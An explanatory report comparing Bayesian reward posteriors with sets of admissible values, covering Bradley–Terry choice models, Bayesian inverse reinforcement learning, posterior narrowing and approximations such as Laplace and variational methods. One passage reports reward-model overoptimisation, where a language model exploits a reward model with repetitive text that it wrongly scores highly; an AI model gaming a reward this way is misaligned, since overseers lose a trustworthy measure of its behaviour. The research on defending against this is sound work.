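# Why Bayesian Reward Posteriors Narrow with Data While Plural Values Need Not

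## What is a reward posterior, and what is a set of admissible values?

Reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what people value from their choices. These methods produce a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number, with higher numbers meaning better. Researchers use reward functions to train robots and language models because few people could write down in advance everything they want from either. A Bayesian reward learner keeps a probability distribution over all the reward functions that might explain the choices so far, rather than settling on one. Statisticians call a distribution that takes the data into account a posterior, so this one is called a reward posterior.

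A reward posterior is a learner's probability distribution over what a single unknown reward function might be. It depends on the learner's initial assumptions and normally narrows as the learner observes more choices. An admissible set contains all the value functions that someone may properly use as a standard of evaluation. Some philosophers and economists think more than one standard can be legitimate at the same time, either because people differ or because one person holds values that do not reduce to a common scale. Ten reward functions drawn from a posterior may look like such a set, but each is a guess at the same unknown standard. The definition of an admissible set does not imply that it should shrink as more data come in.

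### How choices become evidence about rewards

For language models the usual data are pairwise comparisons: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To learn from these picks, the learner needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, treats as standard. Write d for the reward gap, meaning the reward of option A minus the reward of option B. The model then assumes that

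P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The person picks A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. A gap of −2 reverses the odds for a gap of 2, so the person picks A 12% of the time.

Only the gap d affects the predictions, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. The size of the gap represents how reliably the person picks one option over the other, which can differ from how much the person cares. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general rule, Boltzmann rationality, which uses a separate parameter β for reliability. At β = 0 choices are completely random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. The formula above fixes β at 1, so the gap reflects both reliability and strength of feeling. A careless person with strong feelings and a careful person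 with mild ones can therefore have the same d.

### The posterior

Bayes' rule tells the learner how to update. If r is a reward function and D is the record of choices, then

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D).

The prior p(r) is the probability the learner assigns to r before seeing any choices. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability of the observed choices if r were the person's reward function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the choices are independent given r, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each comparison. The denominator p(D) is the average of the likelihood over all reward functions, weighted by the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

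A learner might consider only two hypotheses about one person, a gap of +2 and a gap of −2, and find them equally likely. If the person then chooses A once, the posterior puts 88% on +2, because that choice had an 88% chance under +2 and a 12% chance under −2. A learner that started with only 10% on +2 and applied the same rule, also correctly, would put 45% on +2 after the same choice.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward posterior for a learner that watches an expert act instead of asking for comparisons. To show why the learner needs a distribution over rewards, they describe an expert who repeatedly takes an action that leads, by chance, to one of three places. A reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour, so the learner cannot tell from the actions alone which place the expert wants to reach. Their likelihood has the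 same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, with the long-run value of each action in the exponent. The prior depends on the problem. They suggest a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the reward, one that peaks at zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with its weight at the extremes when a few states are goals and the rest are not.

The likelihood is also a modelling choice. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the framework accepts other models of the expert, each of which yields a different likelihood.

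Researchers cannot write most of these posteriors in closed form, so they sample from them. Each sample is a reward function that could have produced the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, in which p(D) cancels. After a while, the points the walk visits are approximately samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir tested this on a problem with 16 states. They generated many reward functions, kept those that had led the expert to the same behaviour, and compared them with the samples. The two sets lay very close together.

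### Admissible sets and dominance

Let U be a set of value functions, each of which counts as a legitimate way to evaluate the options. Option A dominates option B if every u in U assigns A a higher value than B. Leaving exact ties aside, two options are unranked if neither dominates the other.

Economists arrived at this structure by dropping the completeness axiom from the classical theory of choice under risk. Completeness means that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept the other standard axioms and showed that a set U of utility functions can then represent the person's preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state that one lottery (a gamble over outcomes) is at least as good as another exactly when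 its expected utility is at least as high under every u in U. Preferences are complete in the special case where a single function is enough to represent them.

In philosophy, *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) develops a similar idea, starting from the preference orderings that are rationally permissible. One thing is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, meaning that reason requires everyone familiar with both to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Rabinowicz's example is Mozart and Michelangelo, since most people would hesitate to call either one the greater artist or to call them exactly equal.

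Being unranked is different from being tied. Suppose U has two members, with gaps of +2 and −2 between A and B. If a slight improvement to A raises its number by 0.1 under both, the gaps become +2.1 and −1.9. The improved A dominates the old A but is still unranked against B. If A and B had been tied, any improvement to A would have made it rank above B. Rabinowicz takes this test from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls it the Small Improvement Argument.

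In this report, "admissible" describes value functions, but the philosopher Isaac Levi uses a similar term for options. In *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of *Hard Choices* (1986), he holds that a person's value commitments leave a set of permissible ways of evaluating the options, and he calls an option "V-admissible" if it comes out best under at least one of them.

### The same ten numbers

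Suppose someone hands over ten reward functions and, for each, the gap between A and B:

+2.6, +2.1, +1.9, +1.7, +1.2, +0.8, +0.3, −0.4, −0.9, −1.5

If these are posterior samples, at most one of them is the person's actual reward function, and quite possibly none is. Seven of the ten gaps are positive, so the learner's degree of belief that A is better is around 70%, though ten samples give only a rough estimate. The average gap, +0.78, is also useful because Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner should act on the posterior mean to keep its expected loss low.

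If the same ten functions form an admissible set, all ten count as valid. A and B are unranked, whether the gaps split seven to three or nine to one. Copying the last entry fifty times would make a posterior sample weigh heavily against A, but it would not change the admissible set, because a set either contains a function or does not. Doubling every number in one function does not affect dominance either, but under the Bradley–Terry model it gives a new hypothesis, in which the person chooses more consistently.

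The presence or absence of probabilities is not quite enough to distinguish a reward posterior from a set of admissible values. Danan and colleagues give two reasons for working with a set of utility functions, and the formula is the same for both. People may be "intrinsically indecisive", or they may have complete preferences that an observer only partly knows. In the second case, the set expresses ignorance even though it has no probabilities, because one member is correct and the observer cannot tell which. The reader therefore has to find out whether the entries represent a person's indecision or an observer's ignorance.

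Researchers' wording sometimes blurs this distinction. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) treat the reward functions that fit a demonstration as candidates for the demonstrator's true reward function. Their robot estimates how badly it might do under that true function, asks for help where the possible loss is largest, and stops asking when the estimate falls below a threshold. But they also observe that infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal behaviour, and infer that "there is never one 'true' reward function", which out of context reads like pluralism about values.

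*RewardUQ* contains a test that looks even more like dominance. It gives each response an interval of plausible rewards and counts a comparison as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. But an overlap in this test reflects limited feedback, and one use the paper describes is choosing which comparisons to send to people next. If A and B are unranked because legitimate standards conflict, more comparisons may not help rank them.

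### Four sources of variation

Behind the confusion lies the fact that choices, and reward functions inferred from them, can vary for quite different reasons.

The learner may not know what a person wants. Brown and colleagues imagine a person who shows a robot once how to put a vase on the centre of a table. Only the person knows whether the vase has to be in the centre, can go anywhere on the table, or belongs above a cup. Epistemic spread, the variation among posterior samples, measures this kind of uncertainty.

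People's choices also vary at random. Someone who prefers tea might order coffee one morning in eight, for no reason they would later defend. The Bradley–Terry model includes this randomness, so even a learner with the exact difference in reward between tea and coffee could not predict each order.

Variation can also come from disagreement between people. If two people share a bedroom, and every night one wants the window open and the other wants it shut, their disagreement is persistent. Persistent disagreement is what remains between people after each person's random inconsistency has averaged out. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) formally separate it from random inconsistency, but explicitly decline to claim that every case of it is a meaningful plurality of values. That caution seems right, because some lasting disagreements come from a false belief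 that one side has never checked, and a value function is not admissible just because somebody holds it.

A single person can also be in unresolved conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may know all the relevant facts and still have no ranking of the two lives, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. A single reward function cannot express this gap, because it gives each life a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The data may not show the gap either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that an interface that forces a choice between two options can record ties, refusals and incomparability as ordinary choices.

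The word "plurality" covers both the bedroom and the migrant, and the two cases are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can describe both. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) represents an incomplete preference as the rankings shared by every member of a family of complete preferences, and mentions economic cases in which the decision maker really is several agents. In practice, the problem in the bedroom is deciding whose complete ranking to follow, whereas the migrant is one person who has no complete ranking.

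### A population with two groups

A small invented population choosing between two options, A and B, illustrates these distinctions numerically. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, and each person's reward gap stays fixed. The gap is +2 for 60% of people, who each choose A 88% of the time, and −2 for the other 40%, who each choose A 12% of the time.

The population has random inconsistency, since members of both groups pick their less preferred option 12% of the time. It also has persistent disagreement, because the two groups would still prefer different options after averaging each person's repeated choices. It has no conflict within a person, since everyone has a definite gap. The amount of ignorance depends on the learner and on how many choices it has seen.

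The 60% and 40% are the population distribution of values, the shares of people who hold each value function. They are not degrees of belief, since a learner could be certain of both the shares and the two gaps. The shares also don't determine which value functions are admissible. If both are admissible, A and B are unranked, even if the split is 99 to 1. A single torn person could have the same two gaps, +2 by the standard of security and −2 by the standard of freedom, and there would then be no shares of people to count.

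## Why does a reward posterior narrow as data accumulate?

A reward posterior narrows because each choice is more probable under some reward functions than under others, and Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities across choices. After enough choices, a reward function that predicts them even slightly worse than the true one has almost no probability left. This argument assumes that one fixed reward function produces all the choices. It also applies only to features of the reward that affect choices. For other features, some of the prior's spread remains however much data accumulate.

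### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In the Bayesian version that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, the data are demonstrations, recorded as pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ), each giving a state the expert was in and the action the expert took there. The learner already knows which actions are available and how likely each one is to lead from one state to another, so it only has to infer the reward.

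Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward over time, which rules out an expert who sometimes acts at random to explore. They also assume that the expert's way of acting stays the same throughout, so they treat the demonstrations as independent once the reward function is fixed. The likelihood is therefore again a product, with one factor per demonstration.

To find each factor, the learner takes a candidate reward function r and computes Q*(s, a; r). This is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the expert would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A softmax rule turns these values into probabilities:

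P(a | s, r) = exp(α Q*(s, a; r)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b; r)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The parameter α does the work of β in Boltzmann rationality and expresses the learner's confidence that the expert picks good actions. If two actions have long-run values of 3 and 2, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% when it is 3. With two actions the rule is the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward gap d becomes α times the difference in long-run value.

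Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant, whereas *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes it out as above. The denominator depends on r, so treating it as a constant changes the posterior. Giving every action a high value would then be enough to raise a reward function's likelihood.

The learner multiplies the likelihood by the prior, then draws samples from the resulting posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward functions and picks a neighbour at random at each step. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it has a lower one, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so it accepts a neighbour half as probable half the time. Computing Q* for each new candidate takes the most computation. PolicyWalk reduces this work by tracking the current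 best policy and revising it only when it stops being optimal. *Walking the Values* instead proposes long-run values and derives the rewards from them, which is a much easier calculation.

A sampler's convergence to the posterior is separate from the narrowing of the posterior itself. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over a suitably bounded range of rewards, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs for its samples to resemble the posterior grows roughly with the square of the number of states. A longer walk gives a more accurate picture of the same posterior, but only more demonstrations can narrow it. If the posterior is wide, a million samples from it will be just as spread out as a hundred.

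### How the evidence multiplies

In the simplest case, the learner considers only two possible gaps between A and B, +2 and −2. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of +2 by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. If the gap is +2, a typical result of ten comparisons is nine choices of A and one of B. A has then been chosen eight more times than B, so the odds have been multiplied by 7.4 to the eighth power, or about nine million. A learner that began with even odds is now practically certain of +2, and one that began with only 10% on +2 now has odds of about a million to one in its favour.

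Real learners consider a continuous range of gaps, and nearby gaps are harder to tell apart. Suppose the true gap is 1, so that the person picks A with probability p = 0.731, and a rival gap d implies a probability q instead. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, and each comparison adds on average

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the log odds in favour of the true gap. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the log odds against any wrong gap grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the odds themselves grow exponentially.

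The log odds against a rival gap grow faster the further it is from the true gap of 1. After 100 comparisons, the average log odds correspond to a factor of about 65,000 against a gap of 0, about 14 against a gap of 0.5, and only 1.1 against a gap of 0.9. Ruling out 0.9 takes about 10,000 comparisons. For a rival gap d close to the true one, the divergence is approximately ½p(1 − p)(d − 1)², so a rival ten times closer takes a hundred times as much data to exclude. The width of the posterior therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

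All of this assumes that the comparisons are independent given the reward. If someone answers the same question ten times from memory, the ten answers carry little more information than the first. A learner that treats them as independent and multiplies ten likelihood factors will become too confident.

### Posterior consistency and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it closes in on the truth. Write r* for the true reward function and Dₙ for the first n choices. The posterior is consistent if, for every distance ε > 0,

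P(‖r − r*‖ > ε | Dₙ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where the convergence is in probability over the choices that people happen to make. In words, however small a region one draws around the true reward function, the learner eventually puts nearly all its probability inside.

The posterior narrows around the true reward function r* only if the model includes r* and people choose in the way the likelihood assumes. The true function must also be identifiable, meaning that no other reward function in the model would produce the same distribution of choices. Finally, the prior must put some probability on every neighbourhood of r*. A learner that gives zero probability to all negative gaps can never infer one, whatever people choose, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

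The Bernstein–von Mises theorem adds the shape of the posterior and the rate at which it narrows. For large n,

p(r | Dₙ) ≈ Normal(r̂ₙ, I(r*)⁻¹ / n).

Here r̂ₙ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable, and I(r*) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one choice reveals about the reward. The approximation sign means that the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most an amount that goes to zero as n grows. The theorem requires somewhat more than consistency does. The model must have a fixed, finite number of parameters (the theorem usually fails with infinitely many) and a smooth likelihood, the information matrix must be invertible, and the prior density must be continuous and positive at r*.

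The limit does not depend on the prior, so two learners who satisfy these conditions and see the same choices end up with nearly the same posterior. The limit also has a single peak, whereas Ramachandran and Amir remark that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several. Multiple peaks suggest that the learner either has too little data for the limit to be a good approximation or is trying to learn something the data do not identify. If people disagree but the model allows only one reward function, the posterior may still narrow, but there is no r* for it to narrow onto.

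### A population that shares one gap

Suppose everyone in a population has the same reward gap between A and B, d = 1, so their choices differ only through random inconsistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person picks A with probability p = 0.731, and the information in one comparison is p(1 − p) = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. After n comparisons, the precision from the data (one divided by the variance) is 0.197n. Leaving the prior aside, the posterior standard deviation is therefore about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000.

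A prior adds its own precision. For a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that precision is 1 regardless of the amount of data.

| Comparisons | Precision from the data | Precision from the prior | Prior's share | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 34% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 197 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 1,966 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.023 |

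The first row is rough because ten comparisons are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, but it shows how much the prior can matter early on. Suppose two learners have priors with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. After the same ten comparisons, their estimates of the gap still differ by about 0.67, which could be mistaken for a sign that they had studied different people. After 1,000 comparisons, their estimates differ by about 0.01.

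After 10,000 comparisons, the learner has estimated the reward gap to within a few hundredths, but it still assigns a 27% probability to the next person choosing B.

The posterior's width is also a poor guide to how divided the choices are. Information per comparison is highest, at 0.25, when the gap is 0 and choices split evenly. It falls to 0.018 when the gap is 4 and 98% of choices go to A. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 0.06 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so the posterior is almost four times wider where people choose nearly unanimously. It is clear that A is better, but gaps of 4 and 4.3 both predict that hardly anyone will choose B, so telling them apart takes many comparisons.

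### Proofs for reward learners

General consistency theorems do not automatically cover a learning algorithm that chooses its own questions, because each new comparison depends on the answers to earlier ones. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove consistency for this case in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. They apply their work to school assessment, where judges compare pairs of student work and the algorithm estimates a score for each piece.

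The core of the proof is a bound on the posterior probability of score vectors that lie at least some chosen distance from the true one. After K comparisons, and with high probability, this is at most

exp(−cK/4) / P₀(near),

where c is a positive number that reflects how much worse the distant scores predict the outcomes, and P₀(near) is the prior probability of a small region around the true scores. (The bound covers a bounded range of scores, and a separate step deals with the rest.) A badly chosen prior can make P₀(near) tiny, which delays the learner. But it is a fixed number, and the top of the fraction shrinks exponentially, so the delay is finite as long as P₀(near) is not zero.

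Jayasinghe and colleagues assume a finite number of items and require the learner to keep each pair's share of the comparisons above some minimum. A learner that always asks the question it finds most informative might abandon some pairs, so they propose occasionally picking a pair at random. If the average information per comparison also converges, they obtain the Bernstein–von Mises result and a posterior that narrows at the rate 1/√K. Provided that no two items have exactly the same true score, the learner's probability for the correct ranking goes to 1.

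They also ran simulations and scored them with a reliability index, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the average posterior variance to the variance of the estimated scores across items. Both the index and the accuracy of the ranking rose as comparisons accumulated. The index separates uncertainty about each item's score from real differences between items, but it does not measure differences between judges. The proof assumes that each item has one true score, the same for every judge, so it does not apply to a population in which two groups value the items differently.

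For learners that watch demonstrations, the available guarantee is weaker. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers settings where the learner has few demonstrations of the task of interest but many from related tasks whose reward functions it knows. For example, a hospital might know from clinical notes what earlier doctors were aiming for and want to infer a new doctor's aims from a few cases. The method estimates the likelihood from how experts with similar reward functions acted in similar situations, which avoids computing Q*.

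They prove that as both sets of demonstrations grow without limit,

P(‖p(· | r) − p(· | r*)‖₁ < ε | data) → 1 for every ε > 0.

This resembles the definition of consistency above, but the distance is now between predicted behaviours rather than reward functions. Mandyam and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent if every demonstration is equally likely under both. The posterior gathers around the class of reward functions equivalent to the true one, but within that class it can stay as wide as the prior makes it. The theorem requires a bounded space of reward functions and a prior that gives some probability to reward functions whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of the true one. The known tasks also have to cover the range of possible rewards well enough. Mandyam and colleagues describe the theorem as the first such guarantee for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning,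 and they note that it gives no convergence rate.

The weaker guarantee permits errors like those in one of Mandyam and colleagues' experiments. In a grid of 25 squares with a reward only in the upper right corner, the average of the posterior would still have led an agent to that corner, but it gave wrong rewards to some of the other squares. They attribute the errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards with their method, so the result is not clear evidence of non-identifiability. In a harder simulation of sepsis treatment, they measured how much reward an agent would lose by acting on a posterior sample rather than the true reward function. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, the loss under their method was no greater than under the methods they compared it with.

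### When spread survives unlimited data

Some parts of a reward function cannot be learned from choices. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, because the constant cancels in the softmax rule, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. Jayasinghe and colleagues fix the constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero, which does not affect any decision. If the learner does not know α, choices also cannot determine the overall scale of the rewards.

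Reward shaping is a less obvious case, and it applies when the reward can depend on the move from one state to the next. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, this is like giving a walker points for every step towards a destination and taking the same points back for every step away. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities do not change. Two shaped versions of one reward function may therefore assign very different rewards to the same moves, but no demonstration can distinguish them.

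When an expert never visits a state, that can be evidence about the state's reward. Suppose all the demonstrations take place in a kitchen with two doors. One leads to a garden that the expert likes and the other to a hall, and a cellar opens off the hall. An expert who went into the hall would turn round and head for the garden. As long as the cellar is bad enough that this remains the best plan, its exact reward doesn't affect the long-run value of either door. The demonstrations therefore show that the cellar's reward is below some level but not how far below, so they fit a dull cellar and a dangerous one equally well.

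That gap in the learner's knowledge is harmless while the house stays the same. But one reason Ramachandran and Amir give for learning rewards is that an agent can work out a new policy when its environment changes. If someone locks the garden, the learner has to decide about the cellar based on its prior.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, states the general principle that a Bayesian analysis of a model with unidentified parameters is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical. If the prior is improper, meaning that it does not sum to one, the posterior may be improper too. Ramachandran and Amir suggest such a prior, flat over all possible rewards, for a learner that sets no upper bound on them. Under the softmax rule this learner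 has no valid posterior, because it gives the same weight to each of the infinitely many constants that could be added to the reward.

More often, the data determine only part of the reward function. If φ is the part that the distribution of choices determines and φ* is its true value, the posterior approaches p(r | φ = φ*) as n grows. This limit is the prior restricted to reward functions that would produce the true distribution of choices.

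Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare anything across the two pairs. The learner's prior treats the four rewards as independent standard normals. With unlimited data, the learner finds that A beats B by 1 and C beats D by 1, but the gap between A and C remains uncertain. The standard deviation of that gap falls from 1.41 to 1.00 and no further. If the prior had been three times as wide, the final figure would be 3.00. No choice depends on the total for A and B minus the total for C and D, and the distribution of that difference does not change from prior to posterior.

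Everyone in this population may have identical values, in which case the remaining spread reflects only the learner's ignorance about A and C, which nobody was asked to compare. The narrower posterior can also be misleading. Suppose A is better than C by 2.5 and everyone agrees. Before any data, the learner's 95% interval for the gap ran from about −2.8 to 2.8 and contained the true value. Afterwards it runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and excludes the true value, although the data are consistent with any gap between A and C. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive the large-sample form of posteriors for parameters that the data only partly determine. They use it to analyse how Bayesian intervals for such parameters differ from frequentist ones, which must contain the true value at a stated rate whatever that value is.

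Some narrowing does not prove that a quantity is identifiable. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap between A and C fell from 1.41 to 1.00 only because the prior linked that gap to the two gaps the learner could observe. Ramachandran and Amir use such links deliberately in a test with adventure games, choosing a prior under which similar states have related rewards, so evidence about one state also shifts beliefs about its neighbours. A better check is to collect four times as much data and see whether the standard deviation halves, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem predicts for identifiable quantities. If it hardly changes, more of the same data will not help, but a different question might. Asking people to compare A with C, for example, would start to reduce the remaining spread at once.

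## Do practical approximations of the posterior narrow in the same way?

Practical approximations of the posterior only partly narrow with data, and some of their narrowing has little to do with what people chose. A reward model for language has millions or billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate its posterior rather than compute it exactly. The Laplace approximation centers a bell curve on the best-fitting weights. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Epistemic neural networks and ensembles produce many versions of a model and use the differences between their outputs as the posterior's spread.

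The same choices can lead these methods to very different spreads. In the earlier example with four rewards, people compared A with B and C with D, but never compared across the two pairs. The table gives the standard deviations of two gaps after people have compared each pair 100 or 10,000 times. The calculations use a normal likelihood, which makes the Laplace approximation exact. Both gaps start with a standard deviation of 1.41.

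| Gap | Comparisons of each pair | Laplace | Variational, with independent rewards | Ensemble with a pull towards its starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 100 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.035 |
| A − B | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| A − C | 100 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| A − C | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 1.00 |

The variational learner ends up with almost no uncertainty about how A compares with C, although nobody compared them. The ensemble correctly remains uncertain about that comparison, but has far too little uncertainty about how A compares with B.

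### The Laplace approximation

This method first finds the weights ŵ with the highest posterior probability. It then replaces the posterior with

Normal(ŵ, (F + λI)⁻¹),

where F is the curvature of the log-likelihood at ŵ, meaning how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away. Each comparison adds to F, while λ, the precision of the prior, stays the same. If the comparisons keep testing some combination of weights, its variance falls roughly as 1/n, in line with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. If they never test it, its variance stays at 1/λ.

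Suppose every comparison is between two English answers, so the data contain no information about the weight that separates English from Welsh. The standard deviation of that weight stays at 1 if λ = 1 and at 10 if λ = 0.01. For weights that the data do contain information about, the choice of λ soon has little effect.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the method to language reward models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small number of added weights. After ordinary training, they computed the curvature for the added weights only. The variance of a response's reward depends on how sensitive that reward is to each added weight and how uncertain those weights are. Responses unlike the training data should therefore get a larger variance.

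They wanted to use this variance to prevent overoptimisation, in which a language model finds responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly. In one example, a response that kept repeating phrases about quality and compliance scored 7.1 with the small reward model and −0.9 with a larger one they treated as the standard. To test the defence, they sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the ones that a 70-million-parameter reward model scored highest. As they picked from more samples, the larger model's score for the chosen response eventually fell. Subtracting a penalty based on the variance gave considerably better results.

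The larger model also labelled the small model's training data. Because all the labels came from a single fixed rule, the small model's uncertainty could not reflect disagreement among labellers.

Laplace-LoRA has had mixed results since. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian versions of LoRA on question-answering tasks. Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets and used much more memory than the alternatives. It also did worse when the model chose which examples to learn from, starting with only ten. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

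*RewardUQ* uses a cheaper version, which keeps the whole language model frozen and learns only a linear function of its output. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's numerical representations of the chosen and rejected responses, each comparison adds

w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

to the curvature. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. *RewardUQ* leaves out w to save computation. But swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the rest of the expression. For a fixed λ, this version therefore reports the same spread whether annotators all agree, split evenly or reverse every choice they made. Since w is never more than 0.25, leaving it out also at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data dominate the prior.

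### Variational inference

A variational method chooses a family of distributions q(r) that are easy to work with, such as normal distributions in which every weight is independent. It then maximises

E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q ‖ p(r)).

The first term measures how well reward functions drawn from q explain the choices, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. More comparisons add to the first term but do not change the penalty's formula, so q normally narrows.

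The approximation q often narrows too much. Maximising this expression is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the posterior, which penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but much less for missing part of the posterior. In the example, the choices make A's and B's rewards correlated, so if A's is higher than the learner thinks, B's must be higher too. A family of independent rewards cannot represent that correlation. It can match the known gap between A and B only by becoming narrow about each reward separately, which also makes it narrow about the gap between A and C. If A were really better than C by 2.5, the learner would still estimate that gap at about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.032 after 10,000 comparisons of each pair.

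Wang and Blei, in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2019), show that the centre of a variational approximation is more trustworthy than its width. If the model is correct and the data identify its parameters, the variational distribution centres on the true values as data accumulate. Its shape approaches that of the member of the variational family closest to the normal limit of the exact posterior. The data do not identify the gap between A and C, so the result does not apply to it.

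Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use variational inference to build a reward model that adapts to example comparisons in its input, without retraining. For each new pair, the model outputs a probability μ that the first response wins and a concentration τ. Together these define a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, in this case the probability z that the first response wins. A larger τ makes it narrower. When the first response did win and the input contains N examples, the training loss is

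−E[log z] + (λ/N) KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

where λ is now the weight of a penalty rather than the precision of a prior. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution.

Hong and colleagues prove that this loss has a single minimum, at a concentration of τ = 2 + N/λ, which gives the distribution Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). An exact Bayesian with a uniform prior would reach the same distribution after seeing people compare this pair N/λ times and choose the first response every time. Each example counts as ten such wins with λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues select, and as one with λ = 1, even though the examples come from other prompts. With 16 examples, the loss is lowest at τ = 162 for λ = 0.1 and at τ = 18 for λ = 1.

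A trained network need not reach this minimum for every pair, but the formula shows where the narrowing comes from. Hong and colleagues also trained a version with the penalty weight fixed at 0.1, which makes the best τ 12 regardless of N. They then reversed different fractions of the examples and checked whether each version reversed its choices on the same fraction of new pairs. The fixed version's average error fell from 0.20 with 4 examples to 0.14 with 32, while the λ/N version's fell from 0.24 to 0.10. So the fixed version learned from additional examples even though its loss did not favor a narrower distribution as N grew.

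### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a random index z as an extra input. Each value of z gives a different reward function, so sampling z stands in for sampling from the posterior.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built one on Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Their index runs from 1 to 100, and each value adds the outputs of two small networks to the model. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from choices. Where there are many choices, the second network can learn to offset the first, so the 100 versions come to agree. Elsewhere the random differences remain.

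The algorithm generates sixteen responses to each prompt and asks for a choice between the two responses whose predicted choice probability varies most across the 100 versions. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Not all of this gain came from modelling uncertainty, because the algorithm also updated the language model after every batch of choices, while the conventional method collected all its choices first. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate a thousandfold gain at a million choices.

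A simulator built on a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied all the choices. It computed a reward for each response and sampled the choice from the Bradley–Terry model. The choices were therefore randomly inconsistent but showed no persistent disagreement, and uncertainty about a single reward function was enough to guide the questions.

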